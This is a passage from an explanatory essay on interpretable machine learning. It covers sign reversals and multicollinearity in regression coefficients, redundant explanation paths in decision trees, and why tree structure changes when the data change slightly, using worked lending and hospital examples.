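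The conversion loses information. In ordinary linear regression, the pattern is each feature's covariance with the outcome, which an analyst can compute without fitting a model. For the borrowers in the card table, the entry for cards would be positive. That correctly shows that borrowers with more cards default more often, but it hides that the model lowers its estimate for a borrower with more cards and the same debt. Looking at features one at a time can also miss information because, as Martin and Haufe point out, some features are informative only in combination. If an outcome is the product of two independent features that are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, neither feature alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it.

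The same problem affects research on language models. A linear probe is usually a logistic regression that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing it. The probe's coefficients define a direction among the activations, but that direction may not be the model's own representation of the property. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) warns that directions obtained in this way tend to pick up noise and unrelated features. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on two language models to recognise which internal states would produce a correct answer if copied into another run. To get directions that would push the models towards correct answers, they used the averages of the successful and the failed states rather than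 the probes' weights, which also cancel noise and did not point along the difference between the two groups. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) moved step by step from filter to pattern on a set of bird photographs, and the results improved with each step. An accurate probe is still good evidence that the activations contain the information, but its individual weights don't reliably show where.

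### Near-duplicate features

In the card table and the diabetes example, the negative coefficient reflects something real in the data. But multicollinearity, a strong correlation among features, can make coefficients negative when almost nothing in the data supports that sign. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain this with eigenvalues in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, and two features are enough to show how it happens.

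Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from a tax return, and uses a linear regression to predict how much the person will repay. The two standardised incomes have a correlation of 0.98. Their sum varies a lot from person to person, while their difference is almost always close to zero. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix measure this variation, and here they are 1.98 for the sum and 0.02 for the difference. Least-squares fitting divides the evidence about each combination by its eigenvalue:

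$$w_{1,2} = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2 \times 1.98} \pm \frac{r_1 - r_2}{2 \times 0.02}$$

If the incomes have correlations of 0.50 and 0.52 with the amount repaid, the first term is 0.26 and the second is −0.50. The income on the form gets a weight of −0.24, and the income on the tax return gets 0.76. If the correlations are 0.52 and 0.50 in another sample, the weights swap. With a hundred applicants, sampling error alone could easily produce either result, even if the two incomes are equally good predictors and both should have a weight of 0.26.

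The problem would be hard to detect from the predictions. The two incomes are nearly equal, so moving weight from one to the other changes the weighted sum very little, and the error barely increases. The same is true of logistic regression, because its predictions depend on the features only through a weighted sum.

Sharma and colleagues tested the theory on 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. They used linear regression to predict that temperature from 81 features: the number of elements in the material, and ten statistical summaries of each of eight properties, such as atomic mass and atomic radius. Many of the summaries are nearly duplicates. The smallest eigenvalue was about 0.00005, so the fitting multiplied the evidence along the corresponding combination of features by about 20,000.

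They first fitted the model to 500 random resamples of 810 materials each. Many weights varied so much between resamples that their standard deviation was at least as large as their average. They then used samples of 16,200, which made the weights much more stable, and the model predicted well, explaining 74% of the variance in both the training data and new data. But the signs still alternated among similar features. For example, the weights for the mean atomic mass and the geometric mean of the atomic masses had opposite signs, although both features are related to the critical temperature in the same direction.

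Sharma and colleagues call such weights physically inconsistent, which may be too harsh in this case. The ordinary mean exceeds the geometric mean by more when a material combines light and heavy elements. A positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other could therefore capture the spread of the masses, which might matter physically. Still, because the signs are opposite, neither weight can be read by itself as the effect of atomic mass.

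Ridge regularisation, the penalty on squared coefficients, adds a constant α to every eigenvalue before the division. It hardly affects large eigenvalues and greatly weakens the influence of small ones. For the two incomes it works like this:

| Penalty α | Weight on form income | Weight on tax income | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | 0.76 | 27.3% |
| 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.59 | 27.2% |
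| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 26.5% |

In the superconductor data, a penalty of 0.1 also stabilised the weights and removed most of the alternation, while the model still predicted well. But the weights depend heavily on the penalty over a range in which the predictions hardly change, so an analyst can't use accuracy to choose which set of weights to interpret. As the penalty grows, each weight becomes proportional to its feature's separate correlation with the outcome, so an analyst who raises the penalty until every sign looks sensible is gradually replacing the coefficients with those correlations.

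Ridge also leaves other reversals in place. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.3, and a penalty of 0.1 moves the first coefficient only from −0.24 to about −0.13.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that researchers should select fewer features. Dropping one of the two income features loses almost nothing and leaves a coefficient that is easy to read. Dropping debt from the card model would also remove the minus sign, but the new coefficient would measure something different.

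### A low variance inflation factor does not rule out a reversal

Analysts usually check for multicollinearity with the variance inflation factor, or VIF. For each feature, they predict it from all the other features and compute:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict. The VIF is how many times larger the correlations make the coefficient's sampling variance. By a common rule of thumb, values above 10 are severe. In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius had a VIF of about 10,000 and also one of the largest weights. The two incomes have a VIF of 25. With a correlation of 0.7, the VIF is only 1.96, but the sign still reverses.

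Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, found a possible reversal at an even lower VIF, 1.10. They trained linear probes to recognise "up" in the activations of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and applied them to 1,460 phrases such as "pick up". They then used a regression to test whether the probe's score was lower for frequent phrases and for phrases whose verb makes "up" easy to predict. In one version of the experiment, the score's correlation was −0.022 with frequency and −0.129 with predictability, and the two features had a correlation of 0.306 with each other. Putting these into the two-feature formula gives frequency a coefficient of about +0.02, the opposite sign to its own correlation. In the full regression, the coefficient for frequency also changed sign, from −0.09 on its own to +0.05 with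 predictability included.

The VIF couldn't have revealed the reversal, because it is calculated from the features alone. Whether a sign reverses depends on whether the correlation between the features exceeds the ratio of the weaker feature's correlation with the outcome to the stronger feature's. Here that ratio is 0.17, well below the correlation of 0.306 between the features. The coefficient of a feature weakly related to the outcome can therefore change sign even when that feature is only loosely correlated with a stronger one.

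The case is weak evidence about speech models because the 95% intervals for both frequency coefficients include zero. Houghton and colleagues believe that frequency has a real negative effect, which the joint model hides. They consider the alternative that frequency looks negative by itself only because frequent phrases tend to be predictable. They reject it because the two regressions disagree, but the regressions would disagree under either explanation. Fitting each feature alone is still a quick way to find coefficients that change sign and so need an explanation.

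### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their patients in Table 1 and list regression coefficients in Table 2. In 2013 the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland described an error they called the Table 2 fallacy. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains the error as reading every coefficient in such a table as the separate effect of its variable, as if all the coefficients were comparable. A regression adjusts each coefficient for all the other variables in the model, but the right variables to adjust for depend on which effect one wants to know.

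Suppose that, in the card table, having more cards leads people to borrow more. Debt is then a mediator, a step on the way from cards to default. If nothing else influences both cards and default, the total effect of having many cards raises the risk from 28% to 34%. The card coefficient of −0.81 leaves out the part of this effect that runs through debt, so a borrower who relied on it and opened several new cards would probably increase their risk. The debt coefficient in the same model, 1.79, does not have this problem, because cards come before debt and adjusting for them is correct.

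Suppose instead that people who are already in debt open more cards. Debt is then a confounder, a common cause of having many cards and of defaulting. The coefficient of −0.81 describes the effect of the cards, and the comparison of 34% with 28% is misleading. Both explanations produce the same table of defaults and the same regression, so the lender can't tell them apart with more data of this kind and has to know whether the debt or the cards came first.

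Glucose in the diabetes example is also a collider, a variable that two others, here breakfast and diabetes, both affect. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population but negatively related among patients with the same glucose reading.

*Reflection on modern methods* says that when a model is built to estimate the effect of one exposure, such as the effect of chemotherapy on the risk of blood clots, only that exposure's coefficient can be interpreted causally, and only if the causal assumptions hold. Estimating the effect of another variable generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, goes further and says the other coefficients are not worth reporting.

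That is good advice for a study of a single cause. A lender's model has no single exposure, so without further causal work none of its coefficients should count as an effect. But the lender can't leave any out, because understanding how the model treats applicants requires all of them.

### Are linear models white boxes?

Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, conclude from problems like these that linear models don't deserve their reputation for interpretability, and that researchers should treat them like complex models when explaining them. Their strongest argument is that the standard interpretation of any coefficient assumes "holding all other variables constant", which seldom happens in real data because correlated features change together. They acknowledge that analysts could remove correlated features, but say medical researchers usually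 want to keep them all because each has its own clinical meaning. Analysts sometimes remove the influence of a variable such as sex from the other features before fitting, but Salih and Wang object that nobody can then tell from the model how it would behave for men or for women.

Some of Salih and Wang's other objections fail. Linear models can explain individual cases, because multiplying each coefficient by a client's own value gives that feature's exact contribution to the log-odds. Salih and Wang write that the models can't do this because a coefficient is an average over the whole dataset, and they give the example of a client who wants to know why a bank rejected their mortgage. For the applicant in the first section, the two missed payments counted most towards the refusal, adding 1.4 to the log-odds. The models also show how features contribute to each class, which Salih and Wang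 say they don't. With two classes, a feature's contribution to one is its contribution to the other with the opposite sign.

Defenders of linear models can reply that a reversed sign describes the model correctly. For a borrower with high debt, the card model returns 60% if the borrower has few cards and 40% if they have many, as the minus sign predicts. The sign misleads only when someone reads it as a claim about the world, such as "people with many cards are safer borrowers" or "getting more cards makes you safer". On this view, Salih and Wang have shown that linear models don't explain the world, not that people can't understand the models.

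The reply is right about the function, and it answers the objection that a reversed sign makes the model opaque. But some questions about the model's own output can't be answered from its coefficients alone. The card model lowers its estimate when a borrower has more cards and the other inputs stay the same, yet its average estimate is higher for borrowers with many cards (34%) than for those with few (28%). Someone who wants to know whom the lender will turn down needs those averages, and has to know how cards and debt are related to work them out. The reply also helps little when the sign is unstable. The −0.24 coefficient on the form's income correctly describes one fitted formula, but refitting on a new sample of applicants could give 0.76 instead.

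### Forcing the signs

Another response is to forbid unwelcome signs. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, observe that the signs in many linear models contradict experts' views because of correlations between variables. In their method, the analyst lists the values each coefficient may take and can leave out the negative ones. The algorithm then searches for the most accurate model within those limits.

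Sign constraints work best on near-duplicate variables. If neither income may have a negative weight, the form's income gets a weight of 0 and the tax return's gets 0.52, and the variance explained falls only from 27.3% to 27.0%. The result is stable enough to use, provided nobody takes the zero to mean that the form's income is irrelevant, since in another sample the tax return's income might get the zero instead.

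The constraint discards any real information in the negative sign. If the lender requires the coefficient for cards to be positive or zero, the best fit sets it to zero, and the model predicts an 18% chance of default for everyone with low debt and 44% for everyone with high debt. But 60% of borrowers with high debt and few cards defaulted, so the model greatly underestimates their risk. In the diabetes example, the constraint would remove breakfast from the model. The chance of ranking a random healthy patient above a random diabetic one would rise from 0.2% to 2.3%, mostly because of people who had eaten a lot.

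The sign constraint may also rest on a misunderstanding. A loan officer who says that people with many cards are riskier is probably thinking of all the borrowers they have met, and is right about them. But the coefficient compares borrowers with the same debt, and the officer may have no opinion about that comparison. Ustun and Rudin themselves cite Stefan Rüping's warning that people tend to find a statement understandable when they already know it. Forcing a sign can therefore make a model more familiar without making it more accurate or better understood.

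Sign constraints make more sense as rules about how a model may treat people. A lender might decide that a higher income must never count against an applicant, whatever the pattern in the data, and a constraint guarantees this for every possible applicant. The sign then reflects the lender's policy rather than a finding about borrowers.

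## Does the path through a decision tree give the reason for its answer?

A decision tree reaches its answer for each case through a path of tests, so it has no coefficients whose signs could mislead. People usually take that path as the explanation. The path guarantees the answer, because all cases with the same results on those tests end at the same leaf. But it can include tests that made no difference and omit facts that would have been enough by themselves to determine the answer.

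### Tests that make no difference

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has a low income. A tree for this rule needs only three leaves:

- Missed a payment?
  - Yes: refuse
  - No: low income?
    - Yes: refuse
    - No: approve

In a lender's decision tree, an applicant follows the path "no missed payment, low income" to a refusal. If a clerk copies that path into a letter, the applicant gets two reasons, and the first sounds as if a clean record had counted against them. Only the income matters, because the lender would also have refused someone with a low income and a missed payment.

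Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path redundant. The standard they compare it with is now often called a sufficient reason, a minimal set of feature values that fixes the answer. For an applicant with feature values v and answer c, a set S of features is sufficient if the tree's function f satisfies

$$\big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x) = c \quad \text{for every possible applicant } x$$

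and if this stops being true when any feature is removed from S. In the example, S contains income alone.

A program can shorten a path by taking each feature on it in turn, letting that feature have any value, and dropping it if no leaf with a different answer becomes reachable. Here, the program drops the payment record because the "approve" leaf also requires a higher income. It keeps income because letting both features vary makes "approve" reachable. The result is always minimal but may not be the shortest sufficient reason. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can find the shortest one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

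Redundancy also depends on what counts as the tree's answer. The tree in the first section has four leaves with four different risks, and none of its paths is redundant, because changing the result of any test changes the risk. But suppose the lender only tells people whether their risk is above the 25% limit. Three of the four leaves now mean "approve", and the paths to all three are redundant. For example, anyone with fewer than two missed payments gets the loan, whatever their income.

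### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. One was a commercial product from a company called Interpretable AI, which they limited to six tests per path. The other, ITI, grew deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant with the first program and 46.9% with the second, but the datasets differed widely:

| Dataset | Interpretable AI: paths | Redundant | ITI: paths | Redundant |
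|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 254 | 69% |
| Census income | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| Heart disease | 22 | 36% | 8 | 87% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 1% | 2,429 | 6% |

The letter trees have the most paths for both programs, yet few of those paths are redundant, probably because the trees choose among 26 letters, so changing the answer to a test usually leads to a different letter. Redundancy can be much more common in trees that make yes/no decisions, which include most decisions about loans.

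For some datasets, the redundant paths covered up to 98% of the feature space. The feature space contains every possible combination of values, including many that no real person has, so Izza and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such trees can't give a succinct explanation for the vast majority of cases. The extra tests are also often few. On the redundant paths of the two lending trees, about a quarter of the features were unnecessary, which is one or two on a path of six tests. Deep trees have more unnecessary features. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a 40-test path in a tree trained on thyroid data, for which five or six features were enough.

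The same paper examined 24 trees printed as examples in textbooks and articles, and every one had at least one redundant path. One of them is the first tree in the 1984 book by Breiman and three colleagues that described CART, a method for training trees. Two of its four paths are redundant. Algorithms that search for the best small tree also produce redundant paths. One such tree classifies finished games of noughts and crosses by whether the player with the crosses has won. One of its paths tests the centre and all four corners, although crosses in the two right-hand corners are enough to determine the tree's answer.

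Better training couldn't remove all of this redundancy. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, it can refuse applicants who have that sign, but it must check everyone else for the other nine. One path must therefore contain all ten tests, and an applicant who has only the last sign tested gets a reason with ten parts, nine of them irrelevant. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of conditions joined by "or".

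Removing the redundancy from a finished tree is fast, however, averaging 0.06 seconds per tree for the first program, which needed 70 seconds to train one, and 0.29 seconds for ITI. A lender therefore has no technical excuse for sending out the longer reasons.

### Reasons that are not on the path

Suppose an applicant has missed a payment and also has a low income. Their path ends after the first test, so their letter mentions only the missed payment, although the low income alone would have been enough for a refusal. If they wait until the missed payment no longer counts and reapply with the same income, they will be refused again because of that income.

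The lender could also have tested income first. That tree would make the same decisions, but this applicant's letter would mention only income. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, point out that both orders are equally justified and that training usually picks one arbitrarily. They counted such duplicates in the Rashomon set, the set of all trees that perform nearly as well as the best one. For data on whether 6,907 people were arrested again after leaving prison, the set contained about 12,785 trees but only 2,135 different functions. Removing obviously redundant trees eliminated most of the duplicates, but nearly half of the 3,913 trees left were still duplicates.

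The order of tests also matters when information is missing. If the tree starts with income and the clerk doesn't know it, the clerk can't get past the first test, even if a missed payment guarantees a refusal. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the tree as a short logical rule, here "refuse if missed payment or low income". Their method can become extremely slow on some trees, but *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) gives fast algorithms for the same tasks, including checking whether two trees always give the same answer.

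A single sufficient reason can be as arbitrary as a path. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, give a small tree for recognising Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth. A plant with all four goes through four tests. One sufficient reason is that it has fragrant flowers and sympodial growth, and another is that it has one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. For one image of a handwritten digit, they counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some with little in common. They suggest reporting the features that occur in every sufficient reason, as sympodial growth does for the orchid. A program can find these features quickly without listing all the reasons.

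A test that is redundant for explaining a refusal may still matter to someone who wants to reverse it. The first applicant would get the loan with a higher income, but only because they have missed no payments. The second would need both a higher income and no missed payment. Audemard and colleagues call the smallest set of changes that reverses an answer a contrastive explanation. The second applicant needs this explanation more than the path or either sufficient reason.

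*ReasonX* (2026) objects that sufficient reasons also assume that every feature of the case is known. If someone with no missed payments asks about their chances before stating their income, the tree could still give either answer, so there is no decision to explain yet.

### Rules that count or add

Trees are a poor way to express rules in which several factors add up. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least three of five risk factors. A points score can express this rule in one line, by giving one point per factor and refusing at three points, while a tree needs 20 leaves.

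There are ten ways to have exactly three of the five factors, and each needs its own refusal leaf. If two applicants with different sets of three shared a leaf, the tests on its path could have confirmed only the factors they have in common, which are at most two. Someone with just those factors would reach the same leaf and get a wrongful refusal. By a similar argument, each of the ten ways to have exactly two factors needs its own approval leaf. For a rule of "at least k of n", the smallest tree has

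$$\binom{n}{k} + \binom{n}{k-1} = \binom{n+1}{k}$$

leaves. "At least five of nine" therefore needs 252, while the points score still needs one line.

In the 20-leaf tree, 18 paths include unnecessary tests. Removing those tests leaves ten different reasons for refusal, each consisting of three factors. Someone could check all ten and still not notice that the lender is only counting how many factors apply.

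Other rules suit trees better. Suppose the lender judges applicants with a missed payment by their debt, and everyone else by their income. A tree needs four leaves, but no points score can express the rule, whatever the weights. Consider these four applicants:

| Missed payment | High debt | Low income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve |
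| No | Yes | No | Approve |

The two refused applicants have one missed payment, one high debt and one low income between them, and so do the two approved applicants. Both pairs must therefore have the same total score, but the refused pair would need a higher total than the approved pair.

Räz points out that, unlike with a linear model, you can't infer anything about how a tree behaves in one region from how it behaves in another. A tree can therefore treat two groups of applicants differently, but it has to repeat an effect in branch after branch when the effect is the same for everyone.

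### Features that are missing from the tree

People also draw conclusions from the features that a tree doesn't test. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, showing whether each one missed a credit-card payment and whether each one missed a phone bill. The table gives the number who defaulted in each group.

| | Missed a phone bill | Paid phone bills | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a card payment | 135 of 270 | 10 of 30 | 145 of 300 (48%) |
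| Made card payments | 9 of 30 | 67 of 670 | 76 of 700 (11%) |
| All | 144 of 300 (48%) | 77 of 700 (11%) | 221 of 1,000 |

The two features predict default almost equally well, but card payments separate the borrowers better by a single default, so the training algorithm splits on card payments. After that, splitting on phone bills would only separate out groups of 30 borrowers. If the lender requires at least 50 in each leaf, the algorithm stops there, and the finished tree tests card payments but not phone bills.

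Statisticians call this masking. The tree correctly shows that a phone bill can't change the lender's estimate for anyone whose card record stays the same. But phone bills still carry information about default, since a tree that used them instead would be almost as accurate. The lender's decisions are also related to phone bills. If the lender refuses everyone with a missed card payment, it refuses 90% of the people who missed a phone bill and about 4% of those who didn't.

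A logistic regression on the same records would keep both features, with coefficients of about 1.2 for card payments and 1.0 for phone bills. Coefficients can divide shared information in misleading ways, as the near-duplicate incomes showed, but the reader can still see both features. A reader of the tree has to go back to the data to learn that another feature was a close second choice.

### What a short tree still allows

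Izza and colleagues conclude that trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means succinct explanations. A defender of trees can reject that definition in favor of Lipton's simulatability, which asks whether a person can work through the model and get its output. An unnecessary test then only adds one more question for that person to answer. Räz likewise says that the sequence of yes/no decisions helps make trees easy to grasp, though only small ones.

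The defence holds when the goal is to reproduce decisions. With a short tree on paper, an applicant can check whether the clerk followed the rules and work out exactly what would have happened with a different income or payment record. They can do both without knowing which tests were redundant.

It works less well when the applicant receives only their own path. Someone who sees all three leaves of the first tree can tell that their clean record did them no harm, because a missed payment also leads to a refusal. Their path alone doesn't show this. ITI's lending tree has 254 leaves, so even the full diagram would be little help, and the applicant would need a program to find out which tests on their path had mattered.

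## Why does a small change in the data produce a different decision tree?

In the phone-bill example, the algorithm split on card payments because they separated the borrowers better than phone bills did, by a single default. If one borrower had been different, the algorithm could have put phone bills at the top of the tree instead. Near-ties like this are common in tree learning, and the outcome of each one affects every test below it.

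### How a greedy algorithm grows a tree

CART, the classic method, starts with all the training cases in one group and tries every yes/no test it can form from the features. For a numerical feature such as age, it tries every threshold that divides the cases differently. A well-known dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each therefore offers up to 17,040 first tests. The algorithm uses the test with the best score to divide the cases into two groups, then repeats the search within each group. It stops dividing a group when the group is too small or when no test improves the score enough, and that group becomes a leaf.

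The score usually comes from the Gini impurity. In a group where a share $p_k$ of the cases have outcome k, the impurity is:

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, describe this as the chance of mislabelling a random case from the group if its label is drawn at random from the same group. With two outcomes, the impurity is 0 when all the cases agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. The score of a test is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes, and lower is better:

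$$\frac{n_L}{n}\,G_L + \frac{n_R}{n}\,G_R$$

Computer scientists call the method greedy because it picks each test for its immediate score and never revises that choice. *Optimal Survival Trees* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) points out that the method can miss the real pattern in the data because it doesn't account for how a split will affect later splits.

### Two patients can change every test

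Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, half of whom turned out to have a disease, and wants to predict the disease from a blood test and a scan.

| Blood test | Scan | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 33 | 4 |
| Positive | Negative | 7 | 6 |
| Negative | Positive | 6 | 7 |
| Negative | Negative | 4 | 33 |

The blood test puts 40 ill and 10 healthy patients on its positive side, and 10 ill and 40 healthy patients on its negative side. Both sides have an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.320, so the blood test scores 0.320. The scan puts 39 ill and 11 healthy patients on its positive side, and 11 ill and 39 healthy patients on its negative side, so it scores 0.343. The blood test scores lower, so the algorithm puts it at the root.

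Suppose we now remove two ill patients whom the blood test detected and the scan missed. The blood test's positive side then has 38 ill and 10 healthy patients, and the test's score rises to 0.3248. The scan's negative side has 9 ill and 39 healthy patients, and the scan's score falls to 0.3243. The algorithm puts the scan at the root because its score is lower by 0.0005. Entropy, the other common measure of impurity, gives the same reversal.

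A logistic regression on the same records would change only slightly. Its coefficients for the blood test and the scan would go from 2.26 and 1.96 to about 2.1 each. The tree algorithm can't make a small adjustment like that, because it has to put one of the two tests at the root.

Changing the root also changes the tests below it. With the blood test at the root, the algorithm next picks the best test separately for patients with a positive result and those with a negative one. Everyone in each group has the same blood test result, so the algorithm picks the scan for both. With the scan at the root, it picks the blood test for both. Removing two patients has therefore changed every test in the tree. Trees with more features can differ even more. Of the 48 remaining patients with a positive blood test and the 50 with a positive scan, only 37 are in both groups, so a third feature such as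 age may be the best way to divide one group but not the other.

These two patients are hand-picked, since removing only 42 of the 4,950 possible pairs would put the scan ahead. But a new sample changes far more than two records. If the table reflects the wider population, the scan would beat the blood test in about one in three new samples of 100 patients, but almost never in samples of 10,000. More data therefore makes the tests at the top of a tree stable first. Seven levels down, 10,000 patients can fall into 128 groups averaging 78 patients each, and the tests there can easily change from sample to sample.

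### The Rashomon set

In 1996, Breiman called a learning procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause a large change in the model it selects. As Bertsimas and Digalakis recount, he thought this commonly happens when many different models have similar accuracy, so that a slight change in the data is enough to change which one is selected. In 2001, he named the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder.

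Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, give an exact definition for trees. They score a tree t by its share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each leaf:

$$\text{Obj}(t) = \frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{leaves}$$

The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is within a chosen fraction ε of the score of the best tree, t*:

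$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\,t : \text{Obj}(t) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{Obj}(t^*)\,\}$$

For the hospital's original 100 patients and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the best tree uses the blood test alone. It makes 20 errors and has two leaves, so it scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The scan alone makes 22 errors and scores 0.24. With ε at 10%, the limit is 0.242, and all eight trees that use one or both tests fall within it. Some of them check both results before giving an answer that the blood test alone would have given. As a result, the eight trees classify patients in only four different ways: as ill if the blood test is positive, if the scan is positive, if both are, or if at least one is.

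Real datasets have much larger Rashomon sets. With ten yes/no features and up to four tests on a path, there are more than 9.3 × 10²⁰ possible trees. Xin and colleagues' program, TreeFARMS, avoids checking them all by discarding partial trees once it proves that no way of completing them would be good enough. For COMPAS, the re-arrest records from the previous section, they found about 10¹² trees within 15% of the best. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lists the trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop after the first hundred or the first million. It is up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS, and usually took less than ten seconds to produce sets of up to a million trees.

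The size of a Rashomon set depends heavily on the margin, the leaf penalty and the allowed depth, which is presumably why McTavish and colleagues counted far fewer trees for COMPAS. They also found duplicates in records of whether people would accept a shop coupon, where 666 near-optimal trees represented only 55 different functions. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, found 5,497 good trees for home-equity loan records from FICO. Those trees produced only 347 different sets of predictions for the 2,615 borrowers held back for testing. A huge Rashomon set shows that the data allow many different diagrams, but the predictions may vary much less.

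### When the tree changes but its predictions don't

Structural stability is how similar a tree's form stays when the training data change slightly, and predictive stability is how similar its predictions stay. The form can change while the predictions stay similar, and vice versa.

If the hospital's trees have only one test each, the trees built before and after removing the two patients both make 20 errors on the remaining 98, but they give different predictions for 24 of them. The prediction changes from ill to healthy for the 11 patients with a positive blood test and a negative scan, and from healthy to ill for the 13 with the opposite results. If the trees have two levels, every test changes, but both trees divide the patients into the same four groups. The estimated risk stays the same in three of the groups. In the fourth, with a positive blood test and a negative scan, it drops from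 54% (7 of 13) to 45% (5 of 11), and would have done so even if the blood test had stayed at the root.

*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates these two sources of variation in a tree's predictions. Leaf regret comes from estimating a risk from the few cases in a leaf, and structural regret comes from changes in the tests themselves. The paper proves that structural regret disappears as the dataset grows, provided that the tree's structure stabilizes. It may not, because two equally good tests could keep replacing each other however many patients the hospital recruits. Leaf regret can also change who gets treated. If the hospital treats everyone whose risk is above 50%, the drop from 54% to 45% reverses the decision for all 11 patients left in that group.

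Edelhertz and colleagues measured how often trees' predictions change when the training data change, using records of deaths in India, Mexico, Tanzania and the Philippines. They trained trees on 6,115 deaths to choose one of five causes from interviews with relatives, and tested them on another 1,726. Removing one training case changed an average of 0.2% of the predictions. They also trained trees on bootstrap samples. Each sample has as many cases as the original data, but they are drawn at random with repeats, so about 37% of the original cases are left out. Training on these samples changed 31.7% of the predictions. How stable this type of tree seems therefore depends on how much the data change.

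In another experiment, predictions became steadier while the trees stayed as varied as before. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (Rayegan, Li and Menzies, 2026) studied 127 problems from software engineering, such as finding good settings for a program. Testing each setting takes substantial resources, so the algorithm chose between 10 and 200 examples to test and trained a tree on the results. It ran 20 times with different random choices. With the algorithm's default settings, the 20 trees gave similar predictions for 364 of 12,700 test cases. With better settings, including more examples and a different way of scoring splits, the number rose to 1,740, but the trees' structures remained as diverse. Agreement was still low, partly because the training sets were tiny, so we can infer little from this about trees trained on thousands of loans.

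Theory can make trees look more stable than they are. In *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression*, Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) conclude that removing one training case changes the expected loss of a tree with v leaves by at most 1/v on average, and that deeper trees are therefore more stable. Their proof assumes that removing a case affects only the leaf it was in. This assumption fails in the hospital example, where both removed patients were in the leaf for positive blood tests, but the change at the root also reversed the predictions for 13 people in the other leaf.

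### Measuring the distance between two trees

Bertsimas and Digalakis trace one way of measuring stability to Turney in 1995, who gave two trees the same random cases and counted how often they agreed. Others compared properties such as the trees' size and depth. In 2007, Dwyer and Holte combined predictions and structure by estimating how often two trees put a random case into equivalent regions. Comparing two diagrams directly is less useful, because it treats trees as different even when they apply the same tests in another order.

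Bertsimas and Digalakis avoid this by treating each path as a box, defined by the range of values it allows for each feature. If path p allows values of feature j between $l_j^p$ and $u_j^p$, and the feature as a whole runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the distance between two paths with numerical features is:

$$d(p,q) = \sum_j \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2\,(u_j - l_j)} + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{different answers}]$$

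The last term adds a penalty λ, unrelated to the leaf penalty above, if the paths lead to different answers. A program then pairs up the paths of the two trees to minimize the total distance, and adds an extra amount for each unmatched path. Dividing the total by an upper limit turns it into a percentage.

A similar formula works for yes/no features. For the hospital's one-test trees, the distance is 25% of the maximum. The distance between the two-level trees is zero if their leaves give the same answers, because both trees contain the same four boxes.

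The researchers were motivated by the case of a doctor who uses a tree and then receives a new version trained on more patients. Ordinary training on half of a dataset on sarcoma, a type of tumour, produced a tree with four levels that used five features, but training on the full dataset produced a tree with two levels that used two features. The distance between the two trees was 11.2%, which is large given that shifting all of a tree's thresholds by half their range on average gives about 12.5%.

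To get a steadier tree, an analyst can first train many trees on resamples of the early data, and then many more on resamples of all the data. For each tree in the second collection, the analyst calculates its average distance from the trees in the first collection and its AUC on cases held back from training. The analyst then discards any tree that another one beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. This left an average of five trees to choose from. In the sarcoma example, the chosen tree kept the same features when the rest of the data arrived, and only one threshold moved, by about 7% of its range.

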